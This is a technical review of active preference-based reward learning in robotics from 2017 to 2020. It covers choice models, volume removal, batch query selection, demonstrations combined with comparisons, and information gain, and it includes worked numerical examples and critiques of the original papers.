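# Active preference-based reward learning in robotics, 2017 to 2020

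## Background: learning what a person wants from comparisons

Active preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for learning what a person wants a robot to do. The robot shows the person two possible motions, the person picks the better one, and a program uses the answer to revise its estimate of the person's priorities and to compute which two motions to show next. Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia, at the University of California, Berkeley, presented the method in 2017, and Sadigh's group at Stanford, with Erdem Bıyık, extended it over the next three years. Also in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to train deep neural networks. Both groups drew on earlier work on rewards, demonstrations and rankings.

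### Reward functions and demonstrations

A reward function assigns a number to each situation a robot can be in, or to a whole motion, and the robot looks for the behaviour with the highest total. The function has to include everything the designer cares about, and designers forget things. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, had a robot hand pick up a small cardboard box weighted with metal bars. They wrote a reward function by hand to target a certain total force across the fingers. The robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it the right way up, which is hard to specify in terms of finger forces. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add that a reward function can leave out something that becomes important only in a new situation. They also argue that the person who uses the robot, rather than its designer, should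 decide what it optimises.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's demonstrations, so nobody has to write it by hand. The algorithm looks for a reward function under which the demonstration is a reasonable attempt to earn a high reward. In a common version, described in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), the probability that a person gives a particular demonstration is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Good demonstrations are therefore more likely than bad ones, but the model allows for mistakes. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) framed the problem as eliciting preferences, with a probability distribution over what the demonstrator wants instead of a single best guess. Comparison methods also keep such a distribution,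 but they use the person's comparisons as evidence to update it.

Preference-based methods use comparisons because demonstrations are often hard to give. The robots that Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) used in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* have two arms with seven degrees of freedom each. To demonstrate a motion, a person must specify where the hand goes and how the rest of the arm bends at every moment. Jain and colleagues compare this to web search, where naming the best page for a query is much harder than clicking on the better results. Fast movements are even harder to demonstrate. Daniel and colleagues remark that someone who wants to teach a robot to throw a basketball may have to become an expert at it first.

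Even people who perform a task well may not demonstrate what they want a robot to do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), 15 students drove a 9.6-mile simulated track with a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the car performed some of the same manoeuvres in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers did not tell the students that their own driving was included. They also changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded trajectories, because people in the pilot had recognised their own driving by quirks such as braking too early.

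Nine of the 15 students in Basu and colleagues' study preferred a driving style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks, and overall the preferred style was significantly more defensive than their own. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent of the students chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent misidentified their own style.

The sample was small and young, and the simulator gave no sense of motion, which may distort how fast a speed feels. The direction of the preference also varied with the manoeuvre: when a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, the students on average preferred a less defensive style than their own. The results therefore give only weak support for making every car drive defensively, but they better support the narrower claim that a recording of how someone drives can mislead a robot about how that person wants to be driven.

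Galoustian (2021), in *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, reported on a larger Florida Atlantic University survey of 352 people that used similar questions. Most wanted a car that drove like them but less aggressively. According to the university, those who trusted AI and self-driving cars instead wanted the car to match their own driving.

### The model behind a comparison

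A person who compares two motions only has to watch them and choose the one they prefer. To learn from these choices, a program needs a model that relates them to rewards.

A *trajectory* is a finite sequence of states and actions of the robot, and the person sees it as one option. Its *features*, written Φ, are a short list of numbers that describe it. For a simulated car, Basu, Singhal and Dragan used seven, among them speed, distance to other cars, position in the lane and whether the car was reversing. The reward of a trajectory A is a weighted sum of its features:

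R(A) = w · Φ(A)

The researcher picks the features. The *reward weights* w are unknown and express how much the person cares about each feature. The linear form is convenient but fairly restrictive, because it cannot represent someone who likes speed only up to a point unless the researcher includes a nonlinear feature of speed that captures this.

A *query* shows trajectories A and B and asks which one the person prefers. What matters is the difference between their features, ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B). A person who never made mistakes would choose A exactly when w·ψ is positive. Real people do make them, so Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use a softmax *choice model*, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two options, dividing through by the exponential of A's reward leaves

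P(A) = exp(w·Φ(A)) / [exp(w·Φ(A)) + exp(w·Φ(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

This is the Bradley-Terry model from statistics. P(A) is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's reward grows relative to the other's, so the model predicts that errors are most likely when the options are nearly equally good.

To model how often people err, Basu, Singhal and Dragan multiply the rewards by a *rationality coefficient* β, which is higher for people who err less. From a small pilot, they estimated β at 1.6 for plain comparisons and at 5.65 when they also asked people which feature had mattered most. They suspected that the second kind of query produced pairs differing in only a few features, which are easier to judge. If so, the error rate depends on the question as well as the person.

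The program's knowledge of w is a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible weights. Each answer updates it by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer given w) × old belief in w

Each answer raises the probability of the weights that made it likely and lowers the probability of the rest. The update assumes that each answer depends only on w and the current query, so the model does not fit a person whose preferences change during the session. Because w is continuous and the belief over it has no simple shape, Bıyık and Sadigh represent the belief with 1,000 sampled weight vectors.

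They also restrict w to length at most 1. Someone with weights 2w ranks every pair of trajectories just as someone with weights w does, so comparisons without errors could never distinguish the two. In the softmax model, however, a longer w gives larger values of w·ψ and hence more confident predictions, so for features on a given scale, the cap on length also limits how decisive a person can be in the model.

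To measure progress, researchers invent a "true" w, let a program answer queries according to it, and compare the result with the truth. The usual score is the *alignment metric*, the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the learned ones:

m = (w_true · ŵ) / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖)

Here ŵ is the average of w under the current belief. A value of 1 means ŵ and w_true point the same way. This use of "alignment" is unrelated to alignment in AI safety. Computing the metric requires knowing w_true, which is possible in simulation but not with real people. The metric also measures the weights rather than the behaviour they lead to, so Basu, Singhal and Dragan also report regret, which is how much true reward the robot loses when it optimises the learned weights.

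### A worked example

Suppose a car has two features, speed and clearance (the distance it keeps from other cars), both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose also that only two weight vectors are possible, both of length 1 and equally likely at the start. A person with w1 = (0.6, 0.8) likes speed and likes clearance somewhat more. A person with w2 = (0.8, −0.6) likes speed and would rather stay close to other cars.

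In Query 1, trajectory A is 0.6 units faster than B and has 0.7 units less clearance, so ψ = (0.6, −0.7). The person chooses B.

| | w1 = (0.6, 0.8) | w2 = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| w·ψ | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| P(A) | 0.450 | 0.711 |
| P(B) | 0.550 | 0.289 |
| Belief before the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief after the answer B | 0.655 | 0.345 |

The last row comes from multiplying each starting belief by P(B), which gives 0.275 and 0.145, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the person had said A, the belief in w1 would have dropped to 0.388.

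If w1 is correct, this one answer raises the alignment metric from 0.71 to 0.89. The metric is already 0.71 before any question, when the belief is split evenly, because the average of the candidates, (0.7, 0.1), points partly towards each of them. A moderate alignment score is therefore possible even with no information about which candidate is right.

### Preference learning before 2017

Several groups had combined parts of this approach earlier. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, joined preference learning to reinforcement learning by ranking the actions open to an agent in each state, using rankings from simulated runs rather than from a person. At the same conference, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag introduced a human judge in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). They had in mind swarms of small robots, where an expert can hardly demonstrate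 a single robot's behavior and often does not know what that robot should do for the swarm to succeed, but can still tell a better attempt from a worse one. The robot tries out a policy (a rule that maps what it senses to what it does), the expert ranks the attempt against earlier ones, and a linear score fitted to the rankings guides the search for the next policy.

Akrour and colleagues did not choose the features by hand either. An algorithm grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, and the features of an attempt were the fractions of time it spent in each cluster. To decide what to show next, they added to the estimated score a bonus for differing from past attempts, which was a heuristic. They put something more principled in its place a year later, in *APRIL* (2012). Its criterion takes every w consistent with the answers so far, asks how good the better of the new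 attempt and the best old one would be under that w, and averages the result:

value of showing A = average over w of max(w·Φ(A), w·Φ(best so far))

The exact average is intractable, so the algorithm approximates it. The criterion also favours attempts that might turn out well, because an accurate w was only a means to a good policy. On two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and dosing a cancer treatment, the method matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 rankings. Inverse reinforcement learning needed seven iterations on the first problem and two on the second, but it started from an expert's demonstration. A program took the place of the expert throughout.

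The closest forerunner of the Berkeley method is probably Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). They showed a simulated expert pairs of short clips starting from the same state, and modelled the answers as noisy. They kept a Bayesian belief about the parameters of a target policy, not about a reward, and in one variant chose the query that they expected to change this belief most. The expert preferred whichever clip looked more like what the target policy would have done.

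Wilson and colleagues' experiments are early evidence on whether choosing questions helps. On the hill-climbing car, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen ones, and the random pairs tended to look almost identical. On two of the other three problems, choosing questions gave only a slight advantage. In one of those two, a two-link robot swinging up into a handstand, 25 random queries were enough. Active learning is useful when informative questions are rare, which is not true of every problem.

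Another way to get more information from each question is to ask for a richer answer. Daniel and colleagues objected that a ranking yields a single bit, and cited psychological experiments in which people conveyed between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging a stimulus along one dimension. They therefore had an expert rate grasps on a scale from −1000 to 1000, treated the ratings as noisy, and let the robot ask only when its uncertainty was large compared with that noise. The real robot hand learned a good grasp of a box from six ratings in one trial and twelve in another. A third trial took 27, after a thumb joint failed midway and the robot had to find a different grip. Bıyık and Sadigh hold instead that people cannot reliably put a number on a robot's action, and later researchers working with comparisons agree with them.

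Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, asked users for small corrections. A checkout robot proposes a way to move an item, such as a carton of eggs, and the user responds with a slightly better motion. In the 2016 version, the user could pick a better motion from a ranked list on a touch screen, or take hold of the arm and shift one point of its path. Jain and colleagues scored trajectories with the same linear w·Φ and proved that the robot's average shortfall from the best trajectory shrinks at the same asymptotic rate as with optimal demonstrations. But their robot proposes the motions it currently scores highest, rather than looking for those whose comparison would be most informative.

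The choice of questions matters because each answer carries little information. A demonstration shows what the person does at every time step, whereas a comparison, as Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, shows only which option the person prefers as a whole. The answer to a two-option query provides at most one bit. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about ten bits, so it requires at least ten answers, even if every question is chosen perfectly and every answer is correct.

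Ordinary questions reveal far less. In the two-candidate example, the answer B to Query 1 reduces the uncertainty, measured as entropy, only from 1 bit to 0.93. Some questions reveal nothing: for example, with ψ = (0.7, 0.1), both candidates give w·ψ = 0.50 and P(A) = 0.622, so the belief stays at fifty-fifty whatever the person answers. A car or a robot arm can produce a continuum of trajectories, but most pairs are not worth showing, and a person will answer perhaps a few dozen queries before losing patience. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues set out to compute which pair to show.

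## 2017 to mid-2019: volume removal, batches and demonstrations

Most earlier methods searched a fixed or sampled set of candidate questions. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that builds each question from scratch. For a car, this means designing a short traffic scene and two ways of driving through it. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in full. The method made good use of each answer, but it was slow to compute and still needed many answers. The Stanford group worked on both problems over the next two years.

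### Volume removal

The belief starts out uniform over all weight vectors of length at most 1. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw a set of weight vectors from the current belief.
2. Search for a start state, actions for the other cars and two sequences of controls that together make the best question.
3. Show the person the two resulting trajectories and record the answer.
4. Multiply the belief by the likelihood of that answer.

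The first step uses an adaptive Metropolis sampler, which takes a random walk through the space of weights. The sampler proposes a w near its current position. It moves there if the belief is higher at the new point, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new belief to the old. Because the sampler uses only this ratio, the program never has to rescale the belief to add up to 1. The sampler is "adaptive" because it adjusts its proposals to the region it has already covered.

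Without rescaling, the total belief shrinks with every answer, since each update multiplies it by numbers no greater than 1. Sadigh calls this total the volume. If the person chooses A, the share of the volume that disappears is the average of 1 − P(A) over the sampled weights. The program does not know the answer in advance, so it scores a question by the less favourable case:

score = min{ E[1 − P(A)], E[1 − P(B)] }

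*Volume removal* means asking the question with the highest score. With the softmax choice model, 1 − P(A) equals P(B), so the score is the predicted probability of the less likely answer and is at most 0.5. The program therefore looks for the question whose answer is hardest to predict from the current belief.

In the two-candidate example, P(A) for Query 1 was 0.450 under w1 and 0.711 under w2. The average is 0.581, so Query 1 scores 0.419. Now take a Query 2 with ψ = (0.2, −1.4), in which trajectory A is slightly faster than B but keeps much less clearance. The reward difference w·ψ is −1 under w1 and +1 under w2, so P(A) is 0.269 or 0.731 and the score is 0.5. The answer B to Query 2 raises the belief in w1 to 0.731, compared with 0.655 after Query 1. (Two identical trajectories would also score 0.5, a flaw that the Stanford group addressed from late 2019.)

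The score of a question depends on ψ, which is calculated from the features of the two trajectories. Those features depend on the start state and the controls through the car's equations of motion. All of these relationships are differentiable, so the program can search for a high-scoring question with a standard gradient-based optimiser that adjusts the whole scene at once. Both trajectories share a start state and the behaviour of the other cars, so the person compares only what their own car does. However, the search can get stuck at a question that scores higher than similar ones but is not the best overall.

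For the belief update, Sadigh replaced the softmax with a simpler function. With I = +1 if the person chose A and I = −1 if they chose B,

f(w) = min(1, exp(I w·ψ))

Weights that agree with the answer keep all their probability, and weights that disagree lose more of it the more strongly they disagree. The logarithms of f and the softmax are both concave, so the belief never splits into separate peaks, which would make it hard to sample. Unlike the softmax, f always reaches its maximum of 1 at w = 0, so the sampler can start there instead of first solving an optimisation problem to find the peak.

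The drawback is that f ignores how strongly a weight vector agrees with the answer. In Query 1, w1 gave the answer B a probability of only 0.55, but f counts that as full agreement, so the belief in w1 rises to 0.711 instead of 0.655. For Query 2, where the candidates disagree symmetrically, both functions give 0.731.

Sadigh also proved a guarantee relative to the best possible strategy, which may adapt each question to all the earlier answers. Within k·ln(1/ε) queries, volume removal removes, in expectation, at least 1 − ε times the volume that the best strategy removes in k queries. For ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so 30 queries are enough to remove an expected 95 per cent of what the best strategy removes in ten. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a given question removes less volume, in expectation, the later the program asks it.

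The theorem assumes that people err exactly as the softmax predicts, that the update uses the softmax instead of f, and that sampling and optimisation introduce no errors. Sadigh acknowledges that sampling and optimisation both introduce errors in the real algorithm, and that even the best available question may remove very little volume if the car's dynamics allow only poor questions. The theorem also bounds only the volume removed, whereas a user would care about the distance between the learned and true weights.

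### The 2017 experiments

The simulations used a car on a road with one other vehicle. Five features described the car's driving: staying on the road, staying in its lane, speed, heading and distance from the other vehicle. A simulated user answered the questions, and Sadigh scored the results by the alignment metric, averaged over the belief.

She compared the method with two alternatives. The first picked traffic scenes at random, drew two weight vectors from the belief and showed the best trajectory under each. This is a fairly strong baseline because its trajectories are at least sensible ways to drive. The second chose questions actively, but from a sampled set. Volume removal with synthesised questions did significantly better than both (t(1999) = 122.4 against the random scenes and 35.4 against the sampled set, p < 0.0001 for each). The 1,999 degrees of freedom imply 2,000 paired measurements.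 Many of these probably came from successive queries in the same runs, in which case they were not independent and the t-values overstate the certainty.

A further simulation casts doubt on the value of synthesising questions. Sadigh let the methods choose any feature difference ψ directly, without finding two trajectories that produce it. Choosing questions actively still helped, but synthesising them no longer beat searching a sampled set. There are far fewer features than controls, so a sample can cover the possible values of ψ quite well, and searching a list cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Sadigh concluded that synthesis matters when the questions have to be real trajectories. But the computationally intensive search may be unnecessary if a large enough sample of real trajectories also covers the space of ψ. The later batch methods depend on this possibility.

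In the user study, each person answered ten queries, and learning started from a reference belief instead of a uniform one. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, driving optimised for the learned weights, for slightly altered weights and for heavily altered weights. They tended to prefer the driving based on the learned weights. However, most of them ended up with very similar weights, and Sadigh states that the study does not yet show that people can use the method to personalise a car. She attributes this to the features and the simulator. The shared starting belief and the small number of queries may also have contributed, since ten answers can change a belief only by a limited amount.

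### Batches of questions

The 2017 method draws new samples and runs a new optimisation after every answer, while the person waits. Bıyık and Sadigh measured 79.2 seconds per query in the driving simulator and 188.9 seconds for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. At that rate, a hundred Swimmer queries would take more than five hours of computing.

Their solution was to choose ten questions at once. Before the session, the program samples 500,000 pairs of trajectories and stores their feature differences. For each batch, it scores every pair by how uncertain the person's answer would be, keeps the best 200 and selects ten of them. The person answers all ten before the program updates the belief. Selecting the ten is hard because the highest-scoring questions are often nearly the same, and there are about 2 × 10^16 ways to choose ten questions from 200, too many to check.

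Bıyık and Sadigh tried four shortcuts:

- *Greedy selection* takes the ten highest-scoring questions and accepts the duplication.
- *Medoid selection* sorts the 200 feature differences into ten clusters and takes the medoid of each, the member with the smallest average distance to the others. The mean of a cluster would not do, because there may be no pair of trajectories that produces it.
- *Boundary medoid selection* first discards every point inside the convex hull, the outer shell of the 200 points, and then clusters the rest. This pushes the chosen questions further apart.
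- *Successive elimination* finds the two closest points, deletes the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left.

They also extended the 2017 guarantee to greedy selection and successive elimination, but with batches of size b, the bound rises from ln(1/ε) to b·ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best strategy. For batches of ten and ε = 0.05, that is about 30 times as many instead of three. The bound is very weak because the proof uses only the fact that the single best question is always in the batch, and assumes that the other nine contribute nothing. It is also the same for both methods, so it cannot explain why one of them learned faster.

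Bıyık and Sadigh compared the four batch methods without the complications of a robot, using an artificial system whose controls are its features and noisy simulated answers. Successive elimination did best and greedy selection did worst. Successive elimination was significantly better than greedy and medoid selection, but its lead over boundary medoids was not significant at the 5 per cent level. Asking one question at a time gave the best result per query, as expected, since each answer can inform the next question.

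On the simulated robots, the one-at-a-time method did poorly in two of the five tasks: Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad, and Tosser, where a robot throws an object towards two baskets. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its optimiser settled on poor local solutions, which the batch methods avoid by searching a list. Batches were much faster on every task:

| Task | One at a time (seconds per query) | Successive elimination (seconds per query) |
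|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.9 |

Bıyık and Sadigh admit that this comparison may be biased, because the batch methods searched trajectories sampled in advance while the one-at-a-time method optimised over continuous controls. They argue that the sampling is easy to run in parallel, and that a one-at-a-time method with the same stored pairs would still have to sample from the belief and search again for each question.

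The table allows a rough estimate of each change's contribution. A batch of ten Driver questions took about 55 seconds. If nearly all of that time went to a single round of sampling and scoring, asking one question at a time from the same list would also take about 55 seconds per question. The stored list would then account for a speed-up of only about 1.4 times on Driver and 4.6 times on Swimmer, and sharing the work among ten questions would account for the remaining factor of ten.

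Ten people then answered 150 queries chosen by successive elimination in the Driver and Tosser tasks. Most again had similar driving preferences, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. Preferences in the Tosser task varied more. Three people wanted the object in the red basket and the rest preferred the green one, and some of those would rather see it thrown far away than land in the red basket. The learned weights reflected these differences, which is better evidence of personalisation than the 2017 study offered. But learning sensible behaviour took about 70 queries for driving and 100 for tossing, which is a lot to ask of anyone outside a laboratory, and there was no comparison group.

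Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, the journal version, replaced volume removal with information gain and ran new simulations, including one with a Fetch robot arm. It also added a fifth way to choose a batch, based on a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. Give each question i a score q_i for its informativeness, and let S_ij measure the similarity of two questions, from 1 for identical feature differences down towards 0 for distant ones. With the simplest setting of the weights, the probability of choosing questions i and j together is proportional to

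q_i² q_j² (1 − S_ij²)

A pair of informative questions has a high probability unless the questions are similar, and a pair of identical questions has zero probability. For larger batches, the probability is calculated from the determinant of a matrix. Finding the most probable batch exactly is computationally intractable, so the program adds one question at a time, choosing the one that increases the determinant most. Biyik and colleagues report that this method learned better than the four earlier ones, which use only rules of thumb to balance informativeness and variety.

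### Starting from a demonstration

Batches reduce waiting time but not the number of questions a person must answer. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) observed that active comparison methods spend most of their early queries finding the rough region where w lies, and become efficient only after that. Even a clumsy demonstration can indicate that region immediately. Their method, DemPref, therefore uses demonstrations to form an initial belief about w and comparisons to refine it.

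The starting belief is

p(w) ∝ exp(β_D × the sum of w·Φ(D) over the demonstrations D)

where β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. Suppose that the driver in the worked example demonstrates a trajectory 0.5 units above average in speed and 1 unit above average in clearance, and set β_D to 1. The demonstration earns a reward of 1.1 under w1 and −0.2 under w2, so the belief in w1 rises from 0.5 to 0.786. That is more than a single answer to Query 2 achieves. Three such demonstrations would raise it to 0.98, even if the driver had not meant to keep so much clearance. The formula also leaves out a normalising term for how well other trajectories could have scored under the same w, so it favours weights that point towards the demonstrated features whether or not the person could have done better.

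Palan and colleagues tested this starting belief in three simulated tasks, using volume removal to choose the queries. After one demonstration, ten queries estimated w as well as 30 queries without a demonstration in the driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in a reaching task with a Fetch arm. The demonstrations came from a program that optimised the true reward, so they were probably better than a person's would be. In the reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the task being harder, which made the demonstrations poorer and so concentrated the belief on the wrong values of w.

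Palan and colleagues also included the demonstration in the questions. In *iterated correction*, the person ranks two new trajectories together with the demonstration, and the top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's place in the next question. At least one option is always reasonably close to what the person wants, even when the optimiser produces two poor ones. This helped most when the first demonstration was bad. Starting from a bad demonstration in Lunar Lander, ten queries with iterated correction matched about 20 without it. With a good demonstration, ten queries matched about 15, and that improvement was not statistically significant.

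In a 2020 extension of this work, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues concluded that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it is given, because the person chooses it, but the program can choose better comparisons when it already has some information about w.

Fifteen people tried DemPref on a physical Fetch robot, whose arm has seven degrees of freedom, teaching it to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. Each person trained the robot once with inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons but no iterated correction. Palan and colleagues chose these amounts because they gave similar accuracy under both methods with a simulated user. They then trained the robot in simulation on each learned reward, and the participants watched it perform in a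 different layout from the one used in training.

The participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref in future (p = 0.0201 for both). Part of the reason was that inverse reinforcement learning often gave too much weight to avoiding the block, and when the block stood closer to the robot in the test layout, the robot did not try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training layouts would fix this. Because no group used comparisons alone, the study cannot show how much the single demonstration contributed.

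Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard and DemPref required only one demonstration. Several complained about the wait, since the program took about 45 seconds to generate each query, or about 11 minutes for all 15. DemPref still generated its queries one at a time, so it lacked the speed of the batch methods. One participant found it "tricky" to work out what they were being asked to compare, and said it would have helped to know which of the two trajectories was better at avoiding collisions.

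## Late 2019 onward: easier questions and nonlinear rewards

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, argued that volume removal tends to select questions about trajectories that people can hardly tell apart. Their example is a robot that picks up plates and can move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. If nothing is known about which speed the person wants, the question that splits the possibilities in half compares about 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, and nobody can answer that reliably.

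### Where volume removal fails

The 2019 paper scores a question by the share of the belief that the answer is expected to remove. Write E[P(A)] for the average of P(A) over the belief, which is how likely the program thinks the answer A is. That answer removes a share 1 − E[P(A)]. Weighting both answers by their probabilities gives

score = E[P(A)] (1 − E[P(A)]) + E[P(B)] (1 − E[P(B)]) = 1 − (E[P(A)])² − (E[P(B)])²

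The two averages add up to 1, so the score peaks at 0.5 when both are 0.5. Two identical trajectories have the same reward whatever w is, so under the softmax both averages are exactly 0.5. Showing the same motion twice therefore gets the highest score, although the answer reveals nothing about w. The 2017 score, which takes the less favourable answer instead of the average, peaks at the same point.

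The paper's proof mistakenly squares the probabilities before averaging them. Under that formula, a question that every possible user could answer with certainty would score 0. But in the paper's example, such a question is as good as an identical pair if it splits the belief evenly. The theorem holds with the formula above, but the identical pair is only one of many best questions.

Whether this flaw affected the 2017 experiments depends on which likelihood the program used to compute the score. With the simpler function f(w) = min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), an identical pair has ψ = 0 and f = 1 for both answers, so it removes nothing and scores 0, the worst possible score. In the batch paper, which reuses the 2017 objective, Bıyık and Sadigh introduce f to speed up the sampling of w, which suggests that they kept the softmax for the score. But they use the same symbol for both functions, so their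 formula can be read either way. The criticism holds for the softmax version but may not apply to the program that Sadigh and colleagues ran.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the question with the highest *information gain*, the expected fall in the entropy of the belief over w. It can also be written in terms of the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer given w)]

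H is entropy in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if w were known, and it is large when the person finds the choice difficult. The best questions are easy for the person to answer, but their answers are hard to predict without knowing w.

In the running example, the program cannot predict the answer to Query 2 at all, so the first term is 1 bit. A person with either set of weights would pick the worse trajectory 27 per cent of the time, so the second term is 0.840 bits and the gain is 0.160 bits. For Query 1, the gain is 0.981 − 0.930 = 0.051 bits. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0.

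| Question | Volume removal with softmax | Volume removal with f | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1, ψ = (0.6, −0.7) | 0.419 | 0.091 | 0.051 |
| Query 2, ψ = (0.2, −1.4) | 0.500 | 0.316 | 0.160 |
| Identical pair, ψ = (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Both candidates agree, ψ = (0.7, 0.1) | 0.378 | 0 | 0 |

The volume removal columns use the 2017 score. When that score is computed with f, it ranks these four questions in the same order as information gain, because f also removes very little when the rewards are close. If the 2017 program used f in its score, its questions were probably easier than the criticism implies.

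Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, and it works with the batch methods and with a starting belief from demonstrations. Its theoretical support is weaker than the 2019 paper states. The paper claims a guarantee like the one for volume removal because a fixed set of questions has diminishing returns in information. But the program chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, and diminishing returns need not hold then. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), which Dragan and Bıyık co-wrote, reports that no guarantee for information gain is known.

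### "About Equal" and when to stop

People who see no difference between two motions can be given a third answer, "About Equal". The choice model then needs a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) P(A) P(B)

P(B) is P(A) with the rewards swapped, and δ = 0 gives the ordinary softmax. With δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, a person answers "About Equal" to an identical pair 46 per cent of the time. Adding this option also means the identical pair is no longer the best question for volume removal, because its three answers are not equally likely. By the 2019 score, it gets 0.642 and Query 2 gets 0.663.

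Letting people answer "About Equal" reduced the number of wrong answers in simulation. These responses were also informative, since learning slowed in three of the four tasks when Bıyık and colleagues discarded them. The option still helped when the program had to estimate δ.

The same paper has a rule for ending the session. Each question gets a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and the program stops when no available question has an information gain greater than its cost. Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that this is optimal, but it has the same gap as the guarantee, and the rule can stop too early. Suppose there are four equally likely candidates in two pairs, and only three questions are available:

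- X identifies the right pair with 80 per cent reliability, a gain of 0.278 bits.
- Y and Z each separate the members of one pair with certainty, but the answer is a coin toss if the true candidate is in the other pair. Each has a gain of 0.5 bits at the start.

If every question costs 0.51 bits, the rule stops before asking any. But once X is answered, either Y or Z, depending on the answer, would gain 0.8 bits. Asking X and then that second question would gain 1.078 bits in total and cost 1.02, so asking both would have been worthwhile.

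In simulation, the rule stopped asking questions close to the best point. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 simulated users to set the cost so that questions would end once the alignment metric levelled off, then tested it on 100 others. Setting the cost this way requires the true weights. Those are unknown for real people, so someone has to decide how many bits of information a minute of a person's time is worth.

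### Evidence that easier questions help

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on 100 simulated users in each of four tasks: an artificial linear system, the Driver and Tosser simulations, and reaching with a simulated Fetch arm. The program learned faster with information gain in all four, whether or not users could answer "About Equal". Users also gave fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, especially to the early questions, and slightly fewer than with random questions. But the simulated users made mistakes exactly as the program's choice model predicted, so the simulations could not show whether real people find the same questions easy.

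Fifteen people then tried the Driver and Tosser tasks, and 12 worked with a physical Fetch robot. In each task they answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information gain questions easier on a seven-point scale in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced more pairs that they could not tell apart, and the difference was significant in Driver (p < 0.05) and Tosser (p < 0.005).

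At the end, participants compared the best trajectory under each set of learned weights and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). They did this only for Driver and Tosser, because optimising a trajectory for the Fetch arm would have taken too long. The evidence from the physical robot therefore covers how easy the questions were, but not what the robot learned. All of these comparisons use the 2019 paper's definition of volume removal, so they don't show how information gain would compare with a score based on f.

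### Rewards that are not linear

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaced the linear reward w·Φ with an unknown function of the features. Their belief about that function is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A *kernel* specifies how strongly the rewards of two trajectories are related. Here it starts from

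exp(−θ ‖Φ(A) − Φ(B)‖²)

so trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, and θ controls how quickly the relation fades. A further term fixes the reward at 0 for one reference point, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward and could never determine its overall level.

The choice model changes from a softmax to a probit, P(A) = N((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 σ)), where N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and σ sets how noisy the answers are. After an answer, the exact belief is no longer a Gaussian process, so the program uses the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian process centred on the most probable function and matched to the curvature there. It then chooses the next question by information gain, and an identical pair again scores 0.

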